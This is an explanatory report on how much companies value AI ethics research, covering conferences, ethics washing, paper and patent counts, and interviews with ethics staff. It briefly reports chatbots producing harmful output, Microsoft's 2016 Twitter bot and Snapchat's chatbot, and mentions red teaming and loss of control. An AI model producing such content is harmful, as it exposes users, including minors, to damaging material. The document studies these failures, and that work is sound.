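# How much AI ethics research matters to technology companies, and how it affects their reputation

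## What does it mean to call AI ethics peripheral to companies?

AI ethics is research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect people and how people should build and use them. Its main subjects are fairness (does a system make more mistakes about some groups than others?), accountability (who is responsible when those mistakes cause harm?), transparency (can outsiders find out how a system works and what data went into it?) and privacy. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists study these subjects, some at universities and some inside the companies whose products they study. From about 2016, many technology companies hired AI ethics researchers, and several later dismissed some of them or closed their teams. Some observers consider AI ethics an academic speciality with little bearing on what a business wants. Others think that it improves products and that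 a company damages its reputation by neglecting it.

### The field and its conferences

The field has two main conferences, and both first met in 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) grew out of a machine-learning workshop on the same themes. In a press release before its first meeting, at New York University, FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, said it expected more than 450 people, and listed Google and Facebook among its funders. Two prize-winning papers from that year show the range of the research. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson worked out mathematically how much accuracy a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, must lose to be fair. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues studied a risk-prediction tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help screen calls to a child-protection hotline.

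The other conference, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), received 162 submissions in its first year and 748 in 2025 (AIES, 2025). Its chairs wrote in the 2025 programme that the subject was "no longer a niche area of research" but a mainstream concern of academia and industry. The submission figures support the claim about academia but are much weaker evidence about industry, because a field can grow quickly at universities while companies take little notice of it. Not everyone admires the growth. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, describes a "growing cottage industry" and points out that nobody has founded an ethics of differential equations or hammers.

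Companies tend to avoid the phrase "AI ethics". They and management scholars prefer "responsible AI", which covers both the research and the practices meant to apply it. People use the term loosely. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* defines it as a practice, something people do when they design, develop, deploy and govern systems. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, found that of twelve literature reviews on the subject, five never defined the term, while others used it interchangeably with "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI".

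### Why companies hired ethicists

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, began speaking about the ethics of AI in 2016, two senior colleagues formed a company-wide committee called Aether in 2017, and the company added a full-time AI ethics post in 2018.

Elsewhere, companies usually hired ethics staff in response to public crises, as *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes. In one, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Journalists and scholars also exposed racial bias in the error rates of face recognition and of the scores that predict whether a defendant will appear for trial. Engineers at companies building tools for the battlefield or immigration enforcement demanded the right to refuse such work. *On Ethics and Ethicists in Today’s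 Tech Arena* gives much the same account from inside Salesforce, which had appointed a "chief ethical and human use officer". Journalists called the wider loss of goodwill the "techlash".

Money was also potentially at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors in 2018 that AI products could raise ethical problems that might hurt its revenue. One person whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Few laws dealt with AI at the time, so a company could hope to show that it needed no new laws by publishing principles and appointing someone to look after them. A critic quoted in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* called the result "a new form of self-regulation".

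That suspicion is known as ethics washing, which means displaying concern for ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. A company with a defensive motive is not necessarily ethics washing, since fear of a scandal may well lead it to fix the product that would cause one. Ethics washing also differs from what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organisation's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results the practice is meant to bring. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates decoupling with a school principal who introduces a reform but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Everyone in that example may be sincere, whereas a charge of ethics washing implies that the company's aim was to appear ethical.

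### Ethics groups and safety teams

An ethics group is a team inside a company that researches AI ethics or advises product teams on it. These are different jobs, even when the same people do both. A research group publishes papers, and its members care about their standing with other researchers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led one at Google until the company dismissed them. A product review team looks at a planned system before launch and asks for changes. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes one such team, Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies, which advises colleagues on high-impact uses of AI in fields such as healthcare. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) describes the wider task of such staff as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices", which may involve no research.

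A safety team studies or tests for serious harm from AI models, such as misuse by criminals or loss of human control. Its work overlaps with an ethics group's. Suppose a company is about to sell a medical chatbot. A research group might publish a paper on whether the chatbot gives worse advice in Bengali than in English. A product review team would decide whether a hospital can use it before engineers close that gap. The safety team would try to get the chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

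Reports from 2025 and 2026 often group ethics and safety staff together, and there are decent reasons to do so. The research communities have moved closer together. ACM FAccT's call for papers for 2027 lists algorithmic fairness alongside sociotechnical approaches to AI safety and "red teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. The call for AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) includes both labour relations and "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Companies have also merged the functions on paper. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) covers red teaming, emotionally sensitive conversations and poorly served languages together. One developer's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which AI companies describe how they manage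 risk, includes a rule for pausing development of a dangerous model and separate rules for "sensitive uses".

Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked on responsible AI teams, and others on teams for "trust and safety" or civic integrity. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) uses "AI ethics" as shorthand for ethics and governance together.

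AI ethics and AI safety have not fully merged, however. ACM FAccT still turns away work on "purely hypothetical concerns", a rule that would exclude some research on future loss of control. A company can also shrink its ethics group while enlarging its safety team. A headline about cuts to "ethics and safety" may therefore be about people who never worked on fairness, so what the cuts imply about AI ethics depends on which team lost staff.

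### Four claims in one

The statement that AI ethics is peripheral to companies runs together at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Companies do little of the research. Counts of papers and patents bear on this, though they miss whatever a company keeps to itself.
2. The research rarely changes products or decisions. To test this one needs to know what a company would have released without it, so the evidence comes mostly from staff who saw the decisions and from products that changed after a published criticism.
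3. It adds little to revenue. Here the relevant facts are sales, contracts and profits, and the difficulty is that well-run companies may be more likely both to invest in ethics and to make money.
4. Cutting it costs a company little. The possible costs include resignations, refused job offers, lost customers, a lower share price and trouble with regulators.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A company might publish many papers and ignore them, or publish none and still change a product because university researchers found a fault in it. The claims about revenue and about the effects of cuts are the easiest to separate. A fire alarm earns nothing, and a factory that removes it may save money for years before a fire shows why it was needed. If ethics work is like that, its absence from the sales figures is weak evidence about what a company risks by dropping it.

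### Munn's case and Lundgren's reply

Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) is the best-known attack on the field's usefulness, but its target is narrower than its title suggests. The paper takes "ethics" to mean a set of moral principles, and its examples are lists of principles published by companies such as DeepMind and Deutsche Telekom, by governments and by the Vatican.

Munn thinks AI ethics principles fail for three reasons. First, they are meaningless, because words like "fairness" and "well-being" have no agreed definition. One declaration from Montréal asks AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but AI can serve people while the emissions from its computers harm other animals. A company can pick whichever definition suits a product it has already decided to build. Second, the principles are isolated. The industry has a record of sexism and racism, its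 engineers learned little ethics in their degrees, and the principles come too late to change how anyone there thinks. Third, they are toothless, because companies don't have to enforce them. When Google announced an outside council in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles, it gave the council no power to stop a project. A company can therefore do prominent ethics work to protect its reputation, confident that its products and quarterly earnings won't change.

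On this view, rewriting the principles as technical rules does not fix them, because principles conflict with one another and even a single principle is hard to turn into a product feature. Munn also calls the whole effort dangerous because it uses up money and expertise that better approaches need. This last claim is the weakest, because it depends on a fixed budget for doing good. A company that scrapped its principles might spend the savings on advertising instead.

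The philosopher Björn Lundgren answered that Munn had confused AI ethics, which is a field of inquiry, with guidelines, which are instructions for what people should do and may draw on the field well or badly. Guidelines for AI are still in a "methodological adolescence", and Lundgren accused Munn of picking the poor ones. The better ones already contain detailed requirements. They can require a developer to choose a definition of fairness, test the system against it and tell users which one it chose, instead of setting one definition for everybody.

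Lundgren also argues that some vagueness in a principle is useful, since two sensible measures of fairness can be impossible to satisfy together. A made-up case shows why. A system flags people likely to default on a loan. Group A and group B have 1,000 members each; 500 people in A will default and 200 in B. The system catches 80% of the future defaulters in both groups, and 80% of its flags are correct in both, which sounds fair. In A it flags 500 people, 100 of them wrongly, so 20% of the 500 reliable borrowers get a false alarm. In B it flags 200, 40 of them wrongly, and only 5% of the 800 reliable borrowers suffer. In general the false-alarm rate equals

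p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s,

where p is the share of the group that will default, v the share of flags that are correct and s the share of defaulters caught. With v and s equal across groups, and short of perfect prediction, the rate has to differ wherever p differs. A principle that says only "be fair" leaves open which equality to give up, and the right choice may vary between lending and medicine.

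Lundgren largely concedes that guidelines cannot be enforced on their own, but argues that law can enforce them, or companies can certify themselves, as they do when they put the European CE mark on a toy. The comparison makes voluntary guidelines look somewhat stronger than they are, because European law requires the mark on the goods it covers. Munn's own remedies include audits, transparency and consulting the people affected, and Lundgren replies that many guidelines already ask for them.

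The exchange is narrower than its titles and tone suggest. Of the four claims, it addresses almost only the one about whether ethics changes products and decisions, and it discusses principles rather than research. Lundgren seems right about Munn's target, but mostly shows what a good guideline could achieve if it were enforced, which leaves open whether companies follow the guidelines they have. Munn's view of research is closer to the defenders' view than the article's title implies. Munn praises Gebru and colleagues for two products of what is ordinarily called AI ethics research: a set of face images balanced by gender and skin type, and "datasheets", standard documents that record how a dataset was made and what its limits are.

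Neither author examines how much research companies do. Munn mentions revenue only in passing, saying that ethics leaves quarterly earnings undisturbed, which does not quite mean that it could never add to them. His remark about a reputational buffer is a bigger problem for citing Munn for the view that AI ethics does not matter to companies. If ethics work protects a company's reputation even when it changes nothing else, dropping it could be expensive.

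### Reputation with whom?

Whether it would be expensive depends on the audience. Reputation is what a given audience believes about a company, and a technology company has at least five relevant audiences: researchers, job candidates, customers, investors and governments. Ahlawat and colleagues give a slightly different list of the groups a company tries to satisfy, which includes the media and the general public. Journalists are perhaps better thought of as the people who carry news to the five audiences listed here.

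An event changes a company's standing with an audience only if that audience hears of it and thinks it affects their own dealings with the company. When a company dismisses an ethics researcher after a dispute over a paper, other researchers have to decide whether to trust its publications, accept its grants or work there. Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* reported worries of this kind about academic freedom after Gebru's dismissal. A job candidate in the same field will ask similar questions, while a candidate who hopes to work on databases may never think about it. Customers who use the company's search engine get the same results as the day before. Investors mind if they expect lower profits, but one researcher's departure seldom changes their profit expectations. A government may take an interest if the dispute suggests the company is hiding a defect that the law covers.

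The audiences would react differently to a leak of customers' medical records. Customers and regulators would respond at once, and investors would start estimating the fine, but a computer scientist might still be happy to publish with the company's laboratory. News also spreads from one audience to another, sometimes slowly. Researchers who lose faith in a company may advise a legislature two years later, or steer their students to another employer, so a steady share price in the week of a dismissal is poor evidence that the dismissal did no harm.

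## How much ethics research do companies do, and what is it for?

The claim that companies do little of the research is the easiest of the four to check, because papers and patents are public. A few large companies publish a lot of AI ethics research, and other researchers cite it heavily. Most companies that work on AI publish none, and ethics makes up a smaller share of companies' AI research than of universities'. It is harder to tell why some companies do this research, because a paper on fairness looks much the same whether the company wanted to make its product fairer or to win favor with regulators.

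### How many companies publish

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) counts the papers that 1,771 companies and 100 leading American universities published from 2010 to 2022. A company qualified if it held at least one US patent in a class that covers AI. The initial set included papers on any subject, with about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers from the companies and 5.3 million from the universities. In this kind of count, an industry paper is one with at least one author who works for a company.

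To identify papers on responsible AI, the researchers trained a program on 7,355 examples. Of these, 930 were about responsible AI, mostly from the conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller one on equity and access in algorithms. The program combined two scores for each paper, one based on the abstract, weighted at 70%, and one based on the title and the name of the journal or conference, weighted at 30%. A manual check of 500 papers found that it had classified 92.4% of them correctly. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because responsible AI papers are rare and a program that never applied the label would also be right most of the time. Two other methods, a search for keywords suggested by experts and a classification by Google's Gemini model, gave the same broad pattern, which lends the results some support.

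Of the 1,771 companies, 519 had published AI research. About 179 of those (34.5%) had published at least one paper on responsible AI.

Some accounts of the study give 11.2% instead of 34.5%, including Ahmed (2024), *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, a summary of the first version that its lead author wrote under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Both figures are probably right. The 11.2% seems to be the share of the 519 companies above some minimum number of papers, and the 34.5% the share with any paper at all. Ahmed also wrote that 3.3% of all 1,771 companies showed "meaningful engagement", which is about 58 companies, the same number as 11.2% of 519. He wrote that about 90% of the 1,771 showed no engagement, which leaves roughly 177 companies with some, or 34% of 519. The minimum may have been five papers, since the revised version mentions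 a group of companies with five or more.

The 100 companies with the most AI papers are an odd group for judging the technology industry. They include Schlumberger, Halliburton, Exxon Mobil, Pfizer and Rolls Royce, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. An oil-services company that uses machine learning to interpret rock surveys has little reason to publish on fairness, so we can't judge how much it cares about ethics from its lack of papers on the subject.

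The comparison of the 100 most productive companies with the 100 universities is more useful. Ahmed and colleagues plotted each organisation's number of responsible AI papers against its number of conventional AI papers, meaning those that do not deal with ethics. An extra hundred conventional papers went with fewer responsible AI papers at companies than at universities. The gap remained when they gave more weight to highly cited papers. The companies varied a lot, though, and IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to those of elite universities.

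### Few papers, many citations

At the three ethics conferences, the share of industry papers stayed between about 20% and 23% from 2018 to 2022. At ten leading general AI conferences, it rose from 29% to 37% over the same years. In a wider collection of 36,022 responsible AI papers, which Ahmed and colleagues assembled by keyword from journals and conferences of all kinds, industry's share was roughly 15% or less each year. They also cite the Stanford AI Index for 2022, which reported that the number of industry papers at leading ethics conferences rose 71% in a single year. Industry's share can stay flat despite such a rise if the conferences are growing too.

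Another of their comparisons is weakened by the difference in size between the conferences. More than 250 companies appeared at each of the ten general conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. But the general conferences averaged more than 6,000 papers each in those five years, while FAccT published 383, so companies had far more chances to appear at the general conferences.

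Only about a fifth of the papers from the three ethics conferences had an industry author, but half of the 50 most-cited papers did. Ten of those 50 had an author from Google, and nine had one from Microsoft. Citations measure the attention of other researchers, and a famous laboratory may attract some of that by its name alone. Even so, the figures show that companies as well as universities take part in AI ethics research.

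Company research would be hard to separate from university research. Only six of the 50 papers came entirely from companies. Of the 851 papers at the three conferences, 160 were industry papers and 802 had a university author. That leaves 49 without one, so at least 111 of the industry papers, or most of them, were joint work with universities.

### What companies write about

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 10,408 abstracts from papers by university authors only and 391 from papers by company authors only, using software to group the abstracts by the words they shared. Company authors concentrated on bias, algorithmic fairness, how people interact with AI and "explainable AI" (methods for showing why a model gave a particular output). University authors wrote more about moral questions, human rights, accountability and effects on society. Both wrote about privacy. The researchers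 found the same difference when they used several grouping methods and when they compared the 391 company papers with a random 400 from the universities. In conventional AI research, by contrast, companies and universities covered mostly the same topics.

Part of this difference probably comes from comparing a company with a whole university. A university has departments of sociology, economics and law, and the program sorted their papers too. In the group that Ahmed and colleagues labelled "equitable AI", the most characteristic words were "poverty", "inequality", "income", "economic" and "poor". Some of those papers may have had little to do with AI, which would make academic AI ethics look larger and broader than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar split in the three ethics conferences alone, where papers unrelated to AI are less likely.

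They also report that company authors covered four of ten topics at those conferences in 2018 and seven by 2022, while university authors went from eight to ten. Companies usually took up a topic after academics had introduced it. The company figures are based on at most 49 papers over five years that had no university author. That is an average of fewer than ten a year, which is too few to cover many topics however broad the authors' interests are.

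The narrower range still matters because work on explanation or accuracy usually improves a product that the company has already decided to sell. A paper on whether the police should have face recognition at all could lead the company to give up the product. If companies publish mainly the first kind of research, even a generous count of their papers would be little evidence of whether they examine their own plans.

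### Following papers into patents

Patents cite earlier work relevant to the invention, including research papers, so citations can roughly trace a paper into commercial use. For example, an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several responsible AI papers, including an AIES paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. Ahmed and colleagues matched the papers in their study against a database of more than 32 million citations from US patents and counted how many of each kind had been cited by at least one patent.

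| Papers from 2010–2022 that US patents cited | Industry papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Conventional AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Not about AI | 26,970 | 140,508 |
| Total | 34,590 | 156,140 |

Responsible AI accounts for 0.25% of both the cited industry papers and the cited university papers, so the low share is not unique to companies. If anything, the true figures are slightly lower, because a manual check found a few papers that had been wrongly counted as responsible AI.

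These counts cannot show on their own that inventors neglect ethics research, because they depend on how many papers there were to cite. Suppose companies publish 1,000 papers on conventional AI and ten on responsible AI, and patents cite 100 of the conventional papers and one of the others. The counts differ a hundredfold, yet a paper of either kind had a one-in-ten chance of a citation. A fair test compares those chances. Let r be the number of responsible AI papers that companies published for every 100 on conventional AI. Patents cited 88 against 7,532, or 1.17 for every 100, so the chance for a responsible AI paper, divided by the chance for a conventional one, is

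1.17 / r.

If r is 1.17, industry's responsible AI papers are as likely to appear in a patent as its other AI papers. If r is 2.5, they are a little less than half as likely. The value 2.5 is a reference line on Ahmed and colleagues' charts, not a measured total. For university papers, the chances are equal when r is 2.6, so they would be about equal at 2.5 too. The gap between 88 and 7,532 is therefore compatible with a large disadvantage for industry's ethics research or with hardly any.

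The comparison is also hard to interpret because most AI ethics research is recent, and papers take time to be cited in patents. Ahmed and colleagues also examined a separate set of 141,770 AI patents, which had cited three industry papers on responsible AI and 1,438 on conventional AI. That set ends in 2018, the year FAccT and AIES first met, so there was little responsible AI research to cite. The researchers acknowledge the delay but point out that some AI patents do cite recent papers on other subjects, which suggests that delay does not fully explain the difference.

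Counting patent citations also misses most of the ways ethics research could matter. A company that decides not to launch a product after reading a paper files no patent for that decision, and companies do not usually patent tests for bias or warnings to customers. Ahmed and colleagues give other examples. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, as open-source software. Salesforce has its product teams work through the possible consequences of a planned feature. The software company SAP obtained an international certificate for how it manages AI.

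### Following papers into code

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, looked at patents and code repositories, the online folders where programmers share software. All three worked at Nokia Bell Labs, so this is an industry paper. They started with 174,705 papers from 2015 to 2022 and used a language model to measure how close each abstract was to a list of responsible AI keywords adapted from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST. They kept the closest 1%, or 1,747 papers. Because they chose that cut-off, the sample size doesn't show how large the field is.

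Patents had cited 97 of the 1,747 papers (5.6%), and 860 papers (49%) had code in a repository. The 97 papers cited in patents had also received 37% of the academic citations to the full set. On average, a paper took more than eight years to be cited in a patent and about one year to reach a repository. At that pace, patents would only now be citing work from FAccT's first meeting in 2018.

A fair test needs a rate like this 5.6%, rather than raw counts like those from Ahmed and colleagues. Patents cited about 5% of all the industry papers that Ahmed and colleagues collected, across all subjects. The similarity is only suggestive, because Septiandri and colleagues chose leading conferences and dropped papers with few citations, and both choices push the rate up.

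The 49% figure deserves even more caution. A third of the starting papers came from a website that lists papers with public code, so many papers were in the collection because they had code. A repository also often holds the authors' own program, which shows that others could use the research, not that a company did. Septiandri and colleagues conclude that responsible AI lags behind other parts of the field, because 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language processing papers reached patents or code. That holds only if those figures are compared with the 5.6% of responsible AI papers that reached patents. The responsible AI figure for patents or code is 51%, counting once the 63 papers that reached both.

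In their ranking of institutions, Google came second and Microsoft made the top 20, but the other 18 were universities and public research centres. A company that publishes no ethics research can therefore still draw on plenty of outside work.

### After 2022

Both datasets end in 2022, just as chatbots became mass-market products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cover research up to March 2025, but with a narrower scope. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They split the credit for papers with authors at several institutions.

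By their count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This appears to reverse the finding of Ahmed and colleagues because the two teams counted different kinds of research at different companies. "Safety and reliability" includes much work on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models before release. The five companies are also among the most committed to such research, whereas the 1,771 firms Ahmed and colleagues studied included some that drill for oil. Together, the two studies suggest that the leading developers do plenty of research on how their models behave but much less on the traditional subjects of AI ethics.

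Strauss and colleagues write in their summary that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". In their results section, they make the milder claim that such work is "far more prominent" in what universities produce. The milder claim is easier to believe, and it fits the division between ethics groups and safety teams.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with harm to users and the public. Misinformation came up in about 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Accuracy, which covered invented facts and coding errors, came up in about 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. These percentages rest on small numbers (eight company papers on misinformation and 24 on accuracy), but the pattern makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong,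 while the victims of misinformation are often not customers.

Companies may also have published less research overall. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a drop between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cited reporting that the laboratory might be withholding papers for competitive reasons. Paper counts from then on are a worse guide to how much research a company does.

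### Publishing for reputation

One explanation for companies' ethics research is that it wins trust and helps them avoid regulation. *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, draws on responsible AI and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Ahmed and colleagues summarise its patent analysis as suggesting that companies' responsible AI papers "may serve regulatory or reputational functions" and do not directly inform products.

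The charge of ethics washing also implies that the research changes nothing in what the company sells. The narrow range of topics and the scarcity of patent citations fit this charge, though for the reasons above a missing citation is poor evidence that nothing changed. Rodrigo Ochigame made a version of the charge in a 2019 article for *The Intercept*. The article's subtitle accused large technology companies of manipulating academia to avoid regulation.

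A company could fund ethics research for the sake of its reputation even though publishing a page of principles would be cheaper, because a signal often persuades by being expensive. Research requires salaries for specialists who may later criticise the company in public, and peer review exposes the company's choices to outsiders. A better objection to the view that such research is only for appearances is that a company which publishes to impress a regulator may still fix the fault it has described, if only because the regulator will check.

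Regulation can also lead companies to do substantive work rather than ethics washing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, reports that staff often get funding for responsible AI by pointing to the legal risk under laws such as the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and the rules for finance and healthcare. This works best in organisations that already have strong legal and compliance departments. A bank that must explain why it refused a loan needs a method of explanation that works, but it does not need to publish a paper about it. Legal duties therefore explain spending on responsible AI better than they explain published research.

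Published ethics research could help companies attract AI scientists, as well as appeal to governments. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, argue that competition for these scientists similarly pushes companies to adopt responsible AI principles.

### Publishing to learn

Another explanation is that companies do ethics research to help them understand other people's research. Management scholars use the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. An engineer who has never worked on fairness will struggle to tell which of several hundred papers apply to a lending product, while a colleague who presents at the FAccT conference can probably name the few that do and knows whom to ask about them.

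Ahmed and colleagues find some support for this in their patent data. IBM, Microsoft and Google published responsible AI research at comparatively high rates, and they also held the most patents that cite such research. But these three companies also published more AI papers overall than the rest of the sample. They would probably hold the most patents citing almost any branch of AI, so their lead here may reflect their size. A better test would be whether companies that do more responsible AI research also have a larger share of patents that cite it.

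The finding that companies tend to take up topics after universities do could mean that they are learning from universities, or that they are imitating them for the sake of appearances.

### Publishing because the product needs it

The simplest possibility is that companies study these problems because their own products have them. Buyers may refuse a system that nobody can explain, and a chatbot is less useful if it invents facts. Company research is relatively strong on explanation, privacy and accuracy, all of which have obvious uses in products. Some faults also appear only in very large models, which few universities can afford to build, so companies may be the only ones able to study them early.

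Ahmed and colleagues cite two failed launches. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot on Twitter for people aged 18 to 24, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful content. In 2023 Snapchat's chatbot reportedly produced inappropriate content involving a minor. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that companies more engaged in responsible AI research might have anticipated such problems. They may be right, but two failures can't establish it. That would require knowing how often companies active in this research had bad launches compared with similar companies that did none.

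Product need also explains the gaps in the research well. If companies study what helps them sell, they will tend to neglect harms to people who are not their customers, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, even if they have no wish to deceive.

### Company money in university research

Companies can also influence AI ethics by funding work outside the company. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the threat that large technology companies pose to academic integrity with the threat the tobacco industry posed. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) wrote about "corporate capture" at the FAccT conference, whose early funders included Google and Facebook.

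Technology companies could influence university ethics research without bribing anyone or asking for particular results. University researchers need grants, computing power, data and jobs for their students, and companies can offer all of these. When choosing which proposals to fund, a company can favour a new measure of fairness over a study of whether its product should exist. If enough funding reflects the same preference, young researchers learn which questions lead to a career, and the field shifts towards those questions. A company can steer its own employees' research more directly by reviewing their papers before publication, as Google does.

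Universities still have reasonable grounds for working with companies. Outsiders often cannot study a commercial model without the company's help, so refusing all contact might leave universities with purer research about less important systems. Joint work is also one of the likelier ways for a finding to reach a product. Ahmed and colleagues favour collaboration, but they also want public money for independent research because they think industry's involvement works best as a supplement to it.

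Their topic data suggest that company money has not completely captured academic ethics, though it may have influenced it to a lesser degree. University authors still write more about human rights and moral questions than company authors do, and they usually reach new topics first. If company money had thoroughly reshaped the field, we would expect both groups to write about the same things. But the researchers sorted papers by where the authors worked, so a professor with a large grant from Google counted as a university author. We also can't see what academics would have written with other funding.

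A stronger test would be to follow researchers before and after they receive a company grant and compare them with similar applicants whom the company turned down. Comparing funded and unfunded researchers at only one point in time would not be enough, because companies may choose people who already agree with them.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations for company research overlap, and a large company may well have all three motives in different departments. But the explanations predict different behaviour in some circumstances.

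A change in the law could help show why companies do ethics research. If they publish to influence regulation, they should publish more while legislators are still debating and less once the rules are fixed. The increase should be larger at companies the law would cover than at similar companies it wouldn't. If companies do the research because their products need it, the work should continue after the law takes effect, though perhaps as internal tests.

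Whether a company publishes its ethics research is another clue to what the research is for. A company can use unpublished findings to improve its products, but it has to publish them to improve its reputation. Companies appear to have published less research after 2023, which makes it possible to compare ethics papers with other kinds. If a company kept publishing ethics papers but stopped publishing papers on model design, that would suggest it was concerned with its reputation. If both declined together, the company probably treated ethics research like the rest of its research, or had cut it.

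Researchers could use cuts to ethics groups to test whether companies publish in order to learn. If they do, a company that loses its group should become slower to use outside ethics research, and its later papers and patents should cite less of it than those of a comparable company that kept its group. A paper typically takes eight years to be cited in a patent, so testing the effect of the 2020 to 2023 cuts on patents would have to wait until about 2030.

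The most direct evidence is in companies' records of launch decisions and in the memories of people who took part in them. A researcher with access could pick a fault described in a company's own paper and find out whether the product team knew of it before launch and what they did about it.

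## What stops ethics staff from changing products?

Outsiders rarely see company records of launch decisions, but several research teams have interviewed staff who took part in those decisions. Most of these staff describe decoupling, a gap between a company's practices and their results. For example, a company may test every new model for fairness but still release one that the test shows works badly for older users. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to decoupling. Earlier research had found it where results are hard to measure and where employees champion a cause from outside the organisation.

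The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, so fewer than one in six took part. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns, though the paper does not separate refusals from unanswered messages.

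### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Interviewees described most engineers and product managers as agreeable, but ran into difficulty when a recommendation required extra time or money. Product managers decide what a team builds and when, and usually control the budget for work such as collecting a better dataset. Senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. "Sam" (the names are pseudonyms), who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered teams that liked her suggestions but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training the model, when changing direction was expensive. Ethics staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences.

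The second obstacle is measurement. Many companies judge their teams by "North Star" metrics, a few headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. "James", a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. He assessed whether it should add friction to its AI products, which means deliberately slowing them down. To persuade anyone, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it, and he never saw evidence that strong. A drop in engagement can show up in a test within days, but a harm that the company prevented can't be counted. Engineers willing to test for fairness asked one interviewee what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research gave an answer.

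Reorganisations are the third obstacle. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Reorganisations disrupt everyone's work, but they especially harm people who have no formal authority and rely on knowing whom to ask. "Dave", who worked in trust and safety, used to find out which member of a product team the others listened to and make sure that person attended when he presented his results, but a reorganisation can make that knowledge useless.

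Weak support from senior leaders made all three obstacles worse. "Siva", a director at a large company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Who takes the risk

If no rule allows ethics staff to delay a launch, someone has to choose to object. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to be the one who would spot a serious fault just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Engineers who object also take a risk, because their promotions depend on deadlines and headline metrics. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worst for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Some mentioned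 Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

Relying on individuals also makes the results uneven. Ethics staff worked closely with product teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so the products that most needed a review may have been the least likely to get one.

### Do other studies agree?

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports much the same from interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers could not work out how to mention this work in their performance reviews. Organisations mostly acted under pressure from the press or regulators, so staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Some interviewees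 spoke of stress, and some had left their employers by October 2020.

Metcalf and colleagues put more weight on beliefs. They argue that three older commitments of the technology industry could absorb its commitment to ethics: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. These are roughly the beliefs that talented people have earned the right to decide, that every problem has a technical fix, and that the market is the best judge of what to build. A company with these beliefs might work on evening out face recognition's error rates across demographic groups instead of asking whether to sell it to the police.

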